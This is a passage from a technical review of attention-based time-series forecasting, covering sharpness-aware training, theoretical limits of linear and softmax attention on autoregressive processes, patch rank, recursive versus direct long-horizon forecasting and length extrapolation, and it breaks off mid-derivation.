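X holds 512 past values of each of seven variables, Y holds the next 96 values of each, and W is a fixed random matrix. All entries of X are independent random numbers. The model has one attention layer, a residual connection and a linear output layer:

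f(X) = [X + A(X)XW_VW_O]W′

The attention map A(X) is 7×7 because this model, like iTransformer, compares variables rather than points in time. If W_V is zero, the attention term vanishes and f is the linear baseline, so the model can represent the true solution exactly.

The model fitted its 10,000 training examples closely but did badly on new ones. As a control, Ilbert and colleagues froze the four attention matrices at their random starting values and trained only the output layer W′. The frozen version generalised better, though still not as well as ordinary least squares, so training the attention matrices had made the forecasts worse. During that training, the attention weights moved close to the identity in the first pass through the data and then barely changed.

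Ilbert and colleagues trace the failure to sharp minima, solutions where the training error rises steeply if the parameters change slightly. Suppose two solutions have the same training error, with a curvature of 100 at one and 1 at the other. Moving a parameter by 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss at the sharp solution and 0.005 at the flat one. New data shift the error surface a little, so a sharp solution tends to do worse on them. The trained transformer's curvature was about 10,000 times that of the same network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters ω:

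min over ω of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(ω + δ)

Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. The transformer matched the least-squares solution with SAM, but not with a different remedy that rescales the weight matrices to spread attention more evenly.

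The variables in the test problem are unrelated, so there is no pattern across them for attention to learn. The test shows that an unneeded attention layer can make a forecast worse, but not whether SAM helps attention learn a pattern that exists.

Ilbert and colleagues report that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved the MSE of their transformer by an average of 17% on eight real datasets with a 512-step window. It also improved TSMixer, a forecaster without attention, by 9.6%, so sharp minima are not unique to attention. SAMformer, their transformer trained with SAM and instance normalisation, was 5% better than TSMixer with SAM.

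Researchers disagree about whether SAMformer's learned attention contributes to this. Ilbert and colleagues fixed the attention weights to the identity matrix and found that the learned weights gave an MSE 11.9% better on average. When Liang and colleagues made the same replacement, the root-mean-square error changed by less than 1% on each of the five datasets they tested. Unstable training may explain part of the difference. In the first study, on ETTh1 at H = 336, the identity version had an MSE of 0.512, with a standard deviation of 0.070 over random starts, while SAMformer had an MSE of 0.423, with a standard deviation of 0.001. On Weather, where the identity version trained stably, its MSE at the same horizon was 0.277, compared with 0.276 for SAMformer.

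None of this fixes attention across time steps. Ilbert and colleagues built one version that compares time steps and another that compares variables. The version that compares variables had an MSE about 13% lower, but they trained both without SAM.

### Unnecessary, badly trained or badly fed

Evidence from the standard benchmarks best supports the view that choosing among past patches by content is mostly unnecessary. PatchTST loses 2% when trained without attention, and TimeXer loses less than 2% with one fixed attention map. Better training or better tokens could still reveal a use for attention that current models miss, and the gains of Self-Gating Attention over a fixed map suggest that a small improvement is possible. But Zhou and colleagues proved that linear attention cannot beat the best linear predictor on AR(p) processes.

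PatchTST's failure on the state-machine series needs another explanation, because there the content of the window matters. Poor training and poor tokens are both possible causes. The evidence for poor training comes from attention between variables. Nonlinear embeddings failed to help, but they were tested on Weather, where attention may have had nothing to add anyway. Training PatchTST on the state-machine series once with SAM and once with a nonlinear embedding would separate the two explanations by showing which change, if either, makes the attention layers pick out the latest pulse.

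## What attention can represent: results for linear processes

If a trained attention layer contributes little, either training failed to produce weights that would make it more useful, or no such weights exist. One can distinguish these cases by calculating the lowest error that any setting of the layer's weights could reach on data from a known process. Zhou and colleagues did this for linear attention and one-step forecasts of AR(p) processes.

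### From the window to a cubic formula

Their model receives the last n values of a series, arranged as a set of worked examples. For an AR(2) process and n = 5, the input is this Hankel matrix, in which each column starts one step later than the column before:

| Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | To be completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
| x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
| x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | 0 |

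Each of the first three columns holds two consecutive values and the value that followed them. The last column holds the two latest values and a zero, which marks the place of the forecast. In general the matrix H has p + 1 rows and n − p + 1 columns, and each column is a token. A linear attention layer then computes

LSA(H) = H + (1/n) P H M (HᵀQH)

The product HᵀQH contains a score for every pair of columns. The matrix Q combines the usual query and key matrices, and P combines the value and output matrices. M removes the unfinished column from the values, so that only the completed examples contribute. There is no softmax. The forecast is the number that the layer puts in place of the zero, and it simplifies to

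x̂ₙ₊₁ = bᵀGAx, with G = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ

Here x holds the last p values, the cᵢ are the completed columns, and b and A hold the learned weights. Every entry of G is an average of products of two values from the window. The forecast multiplies these averages by the latest values, so it is a sum of cubic terms, each a product of three values.

For an AR(1) process, one choice of weights gives the forecast αSxₙ, where S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢ₊₁ is the average product of neighbouring values. As the window grows, S approaches ρ₁ times the variance of the series. If α is one divided by that variance, the layer estimates ρ₁ from the window, and its forecast approaches ρ₁xₙ, the best possible. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the forecast also approaches the best possible one for an AR process of any order p.

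The estimate is noisy in a short window. For a series with variance 1 and ρ₁ = 0.8, S has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of about 0.29 at n = 100, so the layer may well multiply the last value by 0.6 in one window and by 1 in the next.

### The strictly positive gap

The main theorem concerns the layer with the best possible weights. Write ρ for the vector of AR coefficients and σ² for the variance of the shocks. For every finite n, the expected squared error of one layer of linear attention is at least

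σ² + ρᵀΔₙρ

where Δₙ is a positive definite matrix, so the second term is above zero unless all the coefficients are zero. The best linear predictor has an error of exactly σ².

To prove this, Zhou and colleagues let every cubic term have its own coefficient. This gives the layer more freedom than it actually has and turns the problem into an ordinary linear regression on the cubic terms. Δₙ measures the part of the last p values that this regression cannot reproduce. Because the coefficients are free, the bound also covers the sum of several heads that take the same matrix as input.

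A sum of cubic terms cannot match the correct forecast ρᵀx on every window. If every value in the window doubles, the forecast doubles, but the sum grows eightfold.

For Gaussian shocks, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because G averages about n overlapping examples and the variance of such an average falls at that rate. Strictly, the theorem gives Δₙ = B/n plus smaller terms. The paper treats a positive definite B as typical but does not prove that B is positive definite for every process. It also extends the result to other symmetric shock distributions with finite sixth moments.

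Adding layers usually reduces the lowest achievable error and cannot raise it, since a new layer with zero weights changes nothing. For two or more layers, Zhou and colleagues prove only that the gap to the linear predictor is at least zero, so they leave open whether a deep stack of linear attention could match that predictor exactly at finite n.

### Experiments on AR(3), AR(5) and AR(7)

The experimental results agree with the theory. Each artificial series had 50,000 steps and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.05, so no forecaster could have an expected squared error below 0.0025. Zhou and colleagues used the first 70% of each series for training and the last 15% for testing. They compared linear attention with ordinary least squares, which estimates the p coefficients from the same training series.

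As the window grew from p + 5 to p + 200 values, the one-step error of a single layer of linear attention fell but stayed above that of least squares for all three values of p. With a window of 100 values and one to five layers, each additional layer helped less than the one before, and the error levelled off at that of least squares. In a separate comparison, a softmax attention layer was slightly more accurate than linear attention but still did not beat least squares.

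### What the gap depends on

The best forecast of an AR(p) process is linear, so no model can have an expected error below σ². The theorem's new result is that linear attention cannot reach σ².

That gap depends on comparing the two models on a single process. In the theorem, the weights are optimized for one fixed set of coefficients, and in the experiments, the training and test windows come from the same series. A linear predictor can therefore store the coefficients as fixed weights, but the attention layer can't, because every weight it applies to the latest values is multiplied by an average that changes from window to window.

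An AR(1) process with ρ₁ = 0.8 and variance 1 shows how much this increases the forecast error. The layer forecasts best when the average it computes hardly varies between windows. If b and A are both proportional to (−ρ₁, 1), that average is the mean squared shock in the window, (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ₊₁ − ρ₁xᵢ)², which the layer multiplies by a constant and by xₙ. At n = 100, its mean squared error exceeds the unavoidable 0.36 by about 0.012, or 3.5%. So the layer can get close to the linear predictor, but only if its weights, like the predictor's, store ρ₁.

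Adding a row of ones to the Hankel matrix removes the gap, because G then contains an entry that is the same in every window, and weights that use only this entry reproduce ρᵀx exactly. An output layer that uses the whole last column would also remove it, because the residual connection keeps the latest values there. PatchTST has such a path from the input to the forecast. The strict gap is therefore a property of a bare attention layer, and it cannot explain why complete transformers do worse than linear models.

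The proof also omits softmax and feed-forward layers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that softmax may make attention more expressive and that feed-forward layers may account for much of a transformer's forecasting ability. They state that they are not claiming transformers cannot fit time series. Their separate theorem that recursive forecasts decay to the mean also applies to every stable linear predictor.

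### Softmax and the search for one token

Leaving out the softmax matters greatly when the useful information is in one token whose position varies. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, using a regression task. Each input has N tokens of random numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in one token. The position of this informative token changes from input to input, and a second hidden set of weights identifies the token. In one version of the task, the informative token has the highest score under these weights. In another, that token is shifted in their direction by an amount that grows with the signal strength ν.

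The attention head uses one learned vector to score the tokens and another to compute a value from each. With softmax, it can reach the lowest error any method could achieve, because the best prediction is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by each token's probability of being the informative one. Given the tokens, that probability is proportional to the exponential of a multiple of the token's score, which is exactly the form softmax computes. The task suits softmax by construction, since a different rule for picking the informative token would give probabilities of a different form.

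Linear attention, which here weights each token by one plus its score, cannot concentrate on a single token. In the highest-score version, its lowest error is 1 − (1 + f²)/N, where f is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Duranthon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the scoring and reading vectors do not mix, an assumption their numerical checks support.

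| Tokens | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0 |

With 42 tokens, the number PatchTST uses, linear attention explains only 14% of the variance. In the shifted version, its lowest error with N tokens is N(N − 1)/(N² + ν(N − 1)). For ten tokens, this error falls from 0.47 at ν = 10 to 0.09 at ν = 100. Softmax attention's error falls exponentially as ν grows.

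Part of softmax's advantage over linear attention comes from normalisation. Suppose there are 1, 2 or 3 tokens with equal probability, and nothing in them shows which one is informative. Softmax can divide its weight equally among the tokens present, which gives an error of 0.39. Linear attention gives each token the same weight however many there are, and its error is 0.50. The two perform equally if the number of tokens is fixed, so this difficulty affects forecasting models that accept windows of any length but not those trained for one length. Two other functions, one of them normalised, gave errors between those of softmax and linear attention.

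These are the lowest possible errors with unlimited training data. With limited data, softmax attention no longer reached the optimum but still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting that Duranthon and colleagues tested. They calculated these errors with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but training from random starting weights produced closely matching errors.

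The tokens in this task are mostly independent random vectors with no temporal order, so the results are not directly about forecasting. They are still relevant to the state-machine series that PatchTST failed on, where the position of the patch with the latest pulse also varies. PatchTST uses softmax attention, so the weakness of linear attention cannot explain that failure. The state-machine task is harder in one respect, because the window contains several pulses and the model has to pick the latest.

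### Heads as a limit on rank

Sharing weights across patches can also make a linear forecast hard for attention. Chen, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Patch Attention Wisely*, analysed a layer without softmax in which one forecast query attends to the patches of the lookback window. The forecast is the sum of the heads' outputs.

A window of L values can be divided into L/s patches of length s, which form the rows of a table. A head applies the same s weights, bᵢ, within every patch, then multiplies the result for patch j by an attention weight αⱼ. The value at position i of patch j therefore gets the weight αⱼbᵢ. These weights form a table of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. With m heads, the forecast's coefficients form a table of rank at most m.

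Suppose a model with a 336-hour window predicts the next hour's electricity demand from the readings 24 and 168 hours before that hour. If the patches are 24 hours long, counting back from the latest reading, both readings are the oldest in their patches. One head can select them because its pattern can pick out the oldest reading in each patch and its attention weights can pick out the first and seventh patches. If the patches are 28 hours long, the model needs two heads because the readings are at different positions in their patches (24 and 28, counting back).

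When the attention weights do not depend on the input and each patch position has its own key, m heads can represent every table of rank m or less. Training such a layer by least squares is reduced-rank regression, a known statistical method. If the attention weights depend on the input, the table can change from window to window, but its rank still never exceeds m. With softmax, Chen and colleagues replace each head with two, because softmax weights are always positive and some coefficients are negative.

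If one linear map compresses every patch to m numbers and the data are Gaussian, no later network, however complex, can beat the best forecast of rank m. This limit does not apply to PatchTST, because it does not compress its patches and its output layer has separate weights for each of them.

### Why a distant horizon need not be simpler

Chen and colleagues show that distant forecasts do not necessarily need fewer heads, even though fast fluctuations die out and only the slowest component of the series remains predictable. They study state-space models, in which a few hidden components evolve linearly and each observation is a noisy mixture of them. The best forecast estimates the hidden components from past observations and projects them forward. Its weights on past values are a sum of geometric sequences, one for each mode of the estimation step.

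A geometric sequence has rank one for any patch length. With a ratio of 0.5 and patches of three values, for example, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 in the first patch and 0.125, 0.0625, 0.03125 in the second, and the second row is 0.125 times the first. Two sequences with different ratios generally need rank two. The horizon H affects only how strongly each sequence counts:

B = Σₖ dₖ(H) uₖvₖᵀ

Here B is the table of coefficients, uₖ is the pattern across patches, vₖ is the pattern within a patch, and only dₖ depends on H. Even when one slow component dominates the distant future, the model may need several sequences to separate it from the faster components and the measurement noise.

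The effect was small in the examples. The ratio of B's second singular value to its first, which measures how much a rank-one table misses, rose with the horizon and settled at no more than 0.038 in one system and 0.0002 in another. The predictable part of the variance fell from 0.83 at one step to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 192 steps, so the absolute loss from using one head also became negligible.

### Patch length and the number of coefficients

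Patch length also determines how many coefficients the model has to estimate. A table of rank m with L/s rows and s columns is the product of two smaller tables with m(L/s + s) entries in total. Of these, m² are redundant, because the heads can exchange parts of their patterns without changing the forecast. The number of free coefficients is therefore

m(L/s + s − m)

as long as m is smaller than both s and L/s. Otherwise the rank limit has no effect, and all L coefficients are free. For a window of 400 values and four heads:

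| Patch length | Patches | Free coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 40 | 184 |
| 20 | 20 | 144 |
| 50 | 8 | 216 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |

The minimum is at s = √L = 20, where the patch length equals the number of patches. PatchTST uses a 336-step window, for which √L is about 18. This is close to its patch length of 16, although its patches overlap.

Fewer coefficients mean less estimation error, but the restricted table may approximate the best forecast less closely. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the prediction error that is the sum of an estimation term and a misfit term. The estimation term is inversely proportional to the number of training windows, while the misfit term does not shrink as windows are added. A patch length near √L therefore minimises the bound if the misfit is similar for all patch lengths or the data are scarce. With enough data, a patch length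 with more coefficients and a better fit makes the bound smaller.

Their simulations used a system with three hidden components and one head whose attention weights did not depend on the input. The table gives the one-step MSE for a window of 144 values. The lowest possible MSE is 0.170.

| Training series | Patch length 1 | Patch length 12 | Patch length 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.194 | 0.328 |
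| 25 | 0.201 | 0.174 | 0.202 |
| 200 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.175 |

At the two extreme patch lengths, the head can represent any linear forecast, so it is equivalent to the linear baseline. With five training series, patches of 12 values give a 39% lower error than single values, because the head estimates 23 coefficients instead of 144. With 200 series, the advantage is under 3%. Attention beats an unrestricted linear model on this linear process only because it is a linear model with fewer coefficients. A linear baseline with the same rank limit could make the same forecasts.

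The rule held fairly well when Chen and colleagues tested it more widely, on nine window lengths L from 36 to 1,600, six horizons and four systems. A patch length of √L was best in 98 of the 216 combinations and within 5% of the lowest error in 137. The rule failed for one system at horizons of eight steps or more, where the best patches were about 0.13√L long.

Extra heads helped only when the best forecast required them. For the three-component system, whose best forecast has nearly rank one, a second head raised the average error in 34 of 36 settings. The team then built a series in which each value depends on the values 5, 30 and 59 steps earlier, each with weight 0.3. With a window of 64 and patches of 8, these three earlier values fall in different patches and at different positions within them, so the best forecast has rank three. The error above the unavoidable minimum was 0.134 with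 one head, 0.068 with two, 0.010 with three and 0.011 with four.

### When the window reveals the process

Everything so far assumes that all windows come from one known linear process, in which case input-dependent weights have nothing to add. Chen and colleagues also consider a mixture, in which each series comes from one of several Gaussian systems and the forecaster does not know which. The best forecast is then

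f(Z) = Σᵤ πᵤ(Z) fᵤ(Z)

where Z is the window, fᵤ is the best linear forecast for system u and πᵤ is the probability of that system given the window. Each fᵤ is linear, but the probabilities depend on the content of the window, so the whole forecast generally is not. A fixed linear model cannot reproduce it.

Linear attention can outperform the best fixed linear predictor when series follow different processes. Suppose half of all series are AR(1) processes with ρ₁ = 0.8, the other half have ρ₁ = −0.8, and all have variance 1. Neighbouring values tend to have the same sign in the first kind and opposite signs in the second. In both kinds, each value tends to resemble the one two steps before, so the best fixed linear predictor forecasts 0.64xₙ₋₁, with an error of 0.59. The attention forecast αSxₙ uses the average product of neighbouring values, S, which is positive for the first kind and negative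 for the second. With α = 0.85 and n = 100, its error is about 0.43, compared with 0.36 for a forecaster that knows ρ₁. This reverses the ranking in the theorem of Zhou and colleagues, because no fixed linear predictor has the right coefficient for both kinds of series.

Estimating ρ₁ by least squares separately in each window would give an error of about 0.364, so the task does not necessarily need attention. The fair comparison for attention on a mixture is therefore a linear model fitted separately to each series, which is how forecasters have traditionally used AR models.

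Chen and colleagues prove their mixture result for an ideal forecaster that computes the probabilities πᵤ exactly, and they did not train an attention model on mixture data. The benefit also requires the systems' past values to have different covariances within the window. If the covariances are identical, the probabilities are the same for every window and the best forecast is again linear.

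## Forecasting further ahead than the model was trained to

The theorems on linear attention compare only forecasts of the next value. To predict 50 or 700 steps ahead, a model trained to predict one step has to use its own forecasts, errors included, as inputs.

### How errors build up

Suppose a series follows an AR(1) process with coefficient ρ₁ = 0.9 and variance 1, and a recursive forecaster has estimated the coefficient as 0.95. After h steps it multiplies the last observed value by 0.95ʰ instead of 0.9ʰ, which adds an average squared error of (0.95ʰ − 0.9ʰ)². This added error rises from 0.0025 at the first step to a peak of 0.067 at the thirteenth, then shrinks because both powers approach zero. If the estimate is above 1, the added error keeps growing. With an estimate of 1.02, the forecast after 100 steps is about seven times the last observed value.

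A direct forecaster fits separate weights for each step ahead, so a mistake at one step does not carry over to the next. This helps most when the model is too simple for the series. Suppose each value is 0.64 times the value two steps earlier plus noise, and the model's only input is the latest value. That value does not help predict the next one, so a recursive model fits a weight of zero and predicts zero at every step. A direct model for two steps ahead fits the correct weight, 0.64.

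Direct estimates are noisier than recursive ones when the simple model is right. In a long record of the AR(1) process with ρ₁ = 0.9, a direct estimate of the ten-step weight has about twice the sampling variance of the tenth power of the estimated one-step weight. Recursion does better here because it correctly assumes that one rule governs every step.

### The best forecast also returns to the mean

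Even a forecaster that knows ρ₁ exactly loses accuracy with distance. If we apply the AR(1) equation h times, we get

xₜ₊ₕ = ρʰxₜ + εₜ₊ₕ + ρεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + ρʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁

The best forecast is ρʰxₜ, and the future shocks make up its error. Their combined variance is σ²(1 + ρ² + … + ρ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾). Since the series itself has variance σ²/(1 − ρ²), the lowest possible mean squared error is

MSE(h) = Var(x)(1 − ρ²ʰ)

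For ρ = 0.9 this gives:

| Steps ahead | Weight on the last value | Lowest possible MSE, as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 99% |

The error passes half the variance after ln(½)/ln(ρ²) ≈ 3.3 steps. With ρ = 0.99 it takes about 34.

Zhou and colleagues prove the same pattern for every stable AR(p) process. Repeatedly feeding the best one-step forecast back in gives exactly the best forecast at every horizon. Its error rises towards the variance of the series, with the gap shrinking geometrically. They call this a collapse to the mean and contrast it with language models, which can solve problems better by writing out longer chains of intermediate steps. But on an AR process the flat forecast is correct, and a direct linear model with the right weights makes the same forecast. A forecast that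 stayed away from the mean would do worse. At ten steps and ρ = 0.9, repeating the last value has an MSE of 1.30 times the variance, compared with 0.88 for the best forecast.

### The extra error of linear attention

What linear attention adds to this unavoidable error is a separate matter. For any forecast g computed from the same history, Zhou and colleagues use the identity

E(xₙ₊ₕ − g)² = MSE(h) + E(x̂ₙ₊ₕ − g)²

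where x̂ₙ₊ₕ is the best forecast. The last term is the avoidable part. For one layer of linear attention it is above zero at the first step, by the one-step theorem, and Zhou and colleagues argue that it generally stays above zero at later steps. The layer therefore reaches any given error level, such as half the variance, no later than the best linear forecast does.

The identity holds for every forecaster, including a softmax transformer or a linear model with estimated coefficients, so only the one-step gap is specific to linear attention. Zhou and colleagues also do not bound how large the avoidable part becomes. Their proof that forecasts decay covers recursions with fixed linear weights, so it does not cover linear attention, which recomputes its weights from each window. They allow that linear attention's error could exceed the variance, which would make it worse than predicting the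 mean.

In one experiment, a single attention layer with a window of eight values predicted 50 steps of an AR(5) process. When the layer received the true values at every step, it followed the series but had a higher error than least squares. When each method received its own forecasts instead, both fell back to predicting the mean, and the attention layer did so sooner. Eight values contain only three examples of five values followed by a sixth, so the layer had very little data to average. The gap in one-step error between the two methods narrows as the window grows, and a longer window might also have delayed the layer's return to the mean.

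### Why a direct model stops at its trained horizon

A linear baseline trained to forecast 720 steps has no row of weights for step 721. PatchTST's output layer and the horizon queries of CATS have the same limit.

Chen and colleagues make the point formally for their attention layer without softmax. Several horizons can share the same heads if each horizon has its own query, which sets how strongly each head counts. The result is a table of learned numbers with one row per trained horizon and nothing for any other. To go further, the model needs a rule that computes these numbers from H, for example

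d(H) = θᵀφ(H)

where φ(H) is a list of chosen functions of the horizon and θ holds learned weights.

The choice of functions greatly affects extrapolation. For the AR(1) process with ρ₁ = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A geometric rule continues them correctly to 0.04 at step 30, while a quadratic curve through the same three points gives 1.94. Recursion produces a rule of this kind automatically because it repeats the same step.

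### Training on short outputs and rolling them forward

Block-wise recursion lets an ordinary direct model forecast further ahead than the output length it was trained on. *To See Far, Look Close* applies it without changing how the models are trained. A model with a 720-step lookback window and a 96-step output needs eight passes to cover 720 steps. In the last pass, the window holds 672 predicted values and only 48 observed ones.

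The experiments vary the lookback, the trained output length and the evaluated horizon independently. Each takes the values 96, 192, 336 and 720, or 24 to 60 weeks for the influenza record. The grid covers eight models and six datasets. These are PatchTST's errors (MSE) on ETTh1 with a 720-hour lookback:

| Trained output | First 96 hours | First 192 | First 336 | All 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.455 |
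| 192 | 0.418 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.473 |
| 336 | 0.437 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.514 |
| 720 | 0.479 | 0.501 | 0.521 | 0.521 |

At 720 hours, the version trained on 96-hour outputs has a 13% lower error than the version trained for the full horizon. Training on 96-hour outputs lowers the 720-hour error for all eight models on this dataset, by 1% to 14%. (The 1% figure, for DLinear, is doubtful because two of its rows repeat the same errors for 336 and 720 hours.) Training for the full horizon also raises the error in the near term. The first 96 hours of PatchTST's 720-hour forecast have an error of 0.479, compared with 0.405 for the version trained on 96-hour outputs.

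On the Weather dataset, by contrast, the 96-step versions of at least six of the eight models had a higher MSE at 720 steps than the direct versions. The table compares four of them, again with a 720-step lookback.

| Model | Trained on 96, rolled forward | Trained on 192, rolled forward | Trained on 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
| PatchTST | 0.345 | 0.331 | 0.340 |
| iTransformer | 0.382 | 0.343 | 0.352 |
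| TimeMixer | 0.334 | 0.320 | 0.313 |

The Weather dataset has 144 readings a day, so a 96-step output covers only 16 hours. With a 192-step output, which covers more than a day, rolling forward beats direct training for the two transformers but not for the other two models.

The paper's summary statistics make the case look stronger than these numbers do. The direct version had the lowest error in 23% of cases on ETTh1 and 30% on Weather, which the paper treats as evidence against matching the trained output to the horizon. But with four trained lengths to choose from, chance alone would give 25%. In another comparison, one rolled-forward version of each model matched or beat separately trained direct versions with the same lookback in over 80% of cases on every dataset. But that version was chosen using the same errors, and the paper counts ties as wins. A tie is certain at one of the four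 horizons because the two versions are the same model there.

Rolling forward did worse when the lookback was short. With the shortest lookbacks, direct forecasting was more accurate on Traffic and on the influenza data. If the lookback and the output are both 96 steps long, the input to every pass after the first consists only of predictions.

The study also extended the horizon for PatchTST and iTransformer until the evaluation period held just one window. On ETTh1, every rolled-forward version beat direct training, and its lead grew with the horizon. On Weather, the 96-step version eventually deteriorated, while those with somewhat longer outputs stayed ahead. The furthest points come from a single forecast, so they are weak evidence about accuracy that far ahead.

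### Whether distant steps disturb training

*To See Far, Look Close* attributes the weakness of direct training to conflicting gradients. It divides a 720-step forecast into four segments and compares the direction in which each would change the model's parameters. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, and a few were partly opposed. The overall gradient was closest to that of the last segment, steps 337 to 720. The paper concludes that distant steps dominate training and leave the near future underfitted.

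The last segment contains 384 of the 720 steps and usually the largest errors, so it would dominate any average. Gradients at right angles do not conflict, since a small update along one segment's gradient barely changes the other segment's error.

DLinear has separate weights for every future step, so no such conflict can arise. Its error over the first 96 hours of ETTh1 still varied between 0.369 and 0.411, depending on the output length it was trained for. Some other part of training, such as when it stopped, must produce differences of that size. Overfitting is another possible cause for PatchTST, whose output layer has 7.5 times as many weights for 720 steps as for 96.

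### A sine wave up to 6,400 steps ahead

Falling back to the mean is a mistake when the series is still predictable. For example, a short linear rule predicts each value of a noise-free sum of sine waves exactly from earlier ones, however far ahead the forecast runs. For a single wave with frequency ω, the rule is xₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ω)xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, used such a series to test PatchTST-FM, a pretrained forecaster that fills in all future patches in one pass. During training, the hidden stretch at the end of a window was at most 512 steps long, unless other hidden blocks adjoined it. The forecasts stayed accurate well beyond that length, at 800 and 1,600 steps, then gradually worsened up to 6,400. Wen and colleagues put the reliable limit at about 2,000 steps and suggest recursive forecasting beyond it, although they otherwise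 prefer a single pass because it avoids feeding errors back into the model. They also note that classical statistical methods predict such patterns easily.

Unlike the decline in the AR(1) example, this one cannot come from unpredictable shocks. It may come partly from a shorter history, because the known values and the forecast share the model's 8,192 positions. A 6,400-step forecast leaves room for at most 1,792 known values. Wen and colleagues show example forecasts of one artificial signal and give no error figures, so the limit of 2,000 is a rough guide.

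On real data, how much the error grows with forecast distance depends on the series. For a coastal dataset with readings every 20 minutes, the model's MASE rose from 0.44 at 9 steps to 1.58 at 216. For Australian solar power, it rose only from 0.63 at 24 hours to 0.68 at 168. These horizons fall within the lengths hidden in training, so the results show how error grows with distance rather than how well the model extrapolates.

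### Inputs longer than those in training

A lookback window longer than the one used in training causes a similar problem at the model's input. The linear baseline has no weight for an extra past value, and PatchTST has no learned position vector for a 43rd patch. Attention itself accepts any number of tokens, so a transformer with a suitable position encoding and output layer can process a longer input, though it may not do so well.

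One cause of failure is the position encoding. Rotary encoding rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair, so that the score depends on the distance between tokens. A pair that rotates 0.0001 radians per token covers 47 degrees over a training length of 8,192 tokens. At four times that distance it reaches 188 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training.

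In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of 8,192 tokens (8K) and tested how well they found a planted item in longer ones. HoPE, one of the encodings they compared, keeps only the fast rotations. HiLS, a form of sparse attention, reads a limited number of selected text blocks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

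| Attention | Position encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Rotary | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | Rotary, slowed for longer inputs | 100 | 99 | 92 | 44 |
| Full | HoPE | 100 | 99 | 75 | 0 |
| HiLS | None | 99 | 92 | 44 | 3 |
| HiLS | HoPE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

YaRN, a method that slows the rotations after training and sharpens the attention weights, restores much of the accuracy. This supports the explanation that unfamiliar angles cause the loss. YaRN helped little on a harder task, following a chain of variable assignments, where accuracy was 21% at 16K and 6% at 32K.

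Leaving out the position encoding does not solve the problem, because a causal model can learn positions anyway. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the average accuracy of HiLS without an encoding rose from 82% to 89% at 8K tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128K. Over the same period, a token's absolute position became easier to read from the network's internal vectors. Hu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the positions that occurred in training.

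The other cause is that attention spreads out over more tokens. A token that scores 5.1 above all the others gets half the weight among 168 tokens but only 9% among 1,680. Multiplying all scores by ln(1,680)/ln(168), or about 1.45, brings its weight back to nearly half. Hu and colleagues tried a similar correction on full attention with HoPE. It roughly halved the increase in entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread, and partly restored accuracy. Another sparse design, NSA, kept its entropy almost as stable as HiLS did, but its accuracy fell from 89% at 8K tokens to 25% at 32K because it ranked the block containing the answer first less often. Stable attention weights are therefore not enough if the model selects the wrong tokens.

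All of this evidence comes from language-type tasks where the answer is in one place among thousands of tokens. The problem could be milder in forecasting. With patches of 16 values, 8,192 time steps make only 512 tokens, and the most useful values are often recent or a fixed number of steps back. A forecasting model can also shorten a long history to the length it was trained on, as PatchTST-FM does.

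A series can gain tokens through finer sampling of the same time span, such as one day recorded in hourly, minute or second readings. For such series, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) proved in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* that a single transformer with fixed parameters can approximate a causal rule at every resolution. The theorem requires that the inputs vary smoothly enough and that the rule approaches a continuous limit as the sampling becomes finer. Each token must also include its relative place in the span. If position enters only through the attention scores, the model cannot reproduce even the fraction of the span that has passed.

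Spreading attention over more tokens is harmless when they come from sampling the same period more finely. A three-hour peak fills 3 of a day's 24 hourly tokens and 180 of its 1,440 minute tokens, so its share of the total weight can stay the same. If the history grows from one day to ten, the peak still has three hourly tokens but shares the weight with 237 others. The theorem of Furuya and colleagues does not cover longer histories. It also guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, not that training at one resolution will find them.

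## Trends and values outside the observed range

A series that keeps growing eventually passes every value in its lookback window. Forecasting it then means predicting values outside the observed range, even if the window and the horizon are no longer than in training. A single softmax attention head cannot do this, because its output is a weighted average. A complete transformer can, but its accuracy depends on how it scales the input and on which trends its training data contain.

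### Why a single head cannot continue 10, 12, 14

An attention head returns Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where softmax makes every weight aⱼ positive and the weights add up to one. If the values vⱼ are single numbers between a minimum m and a maximum M, then

m = Σⱼ aⱼm ≤ Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ ≤ Σⱼ aⱼM = M

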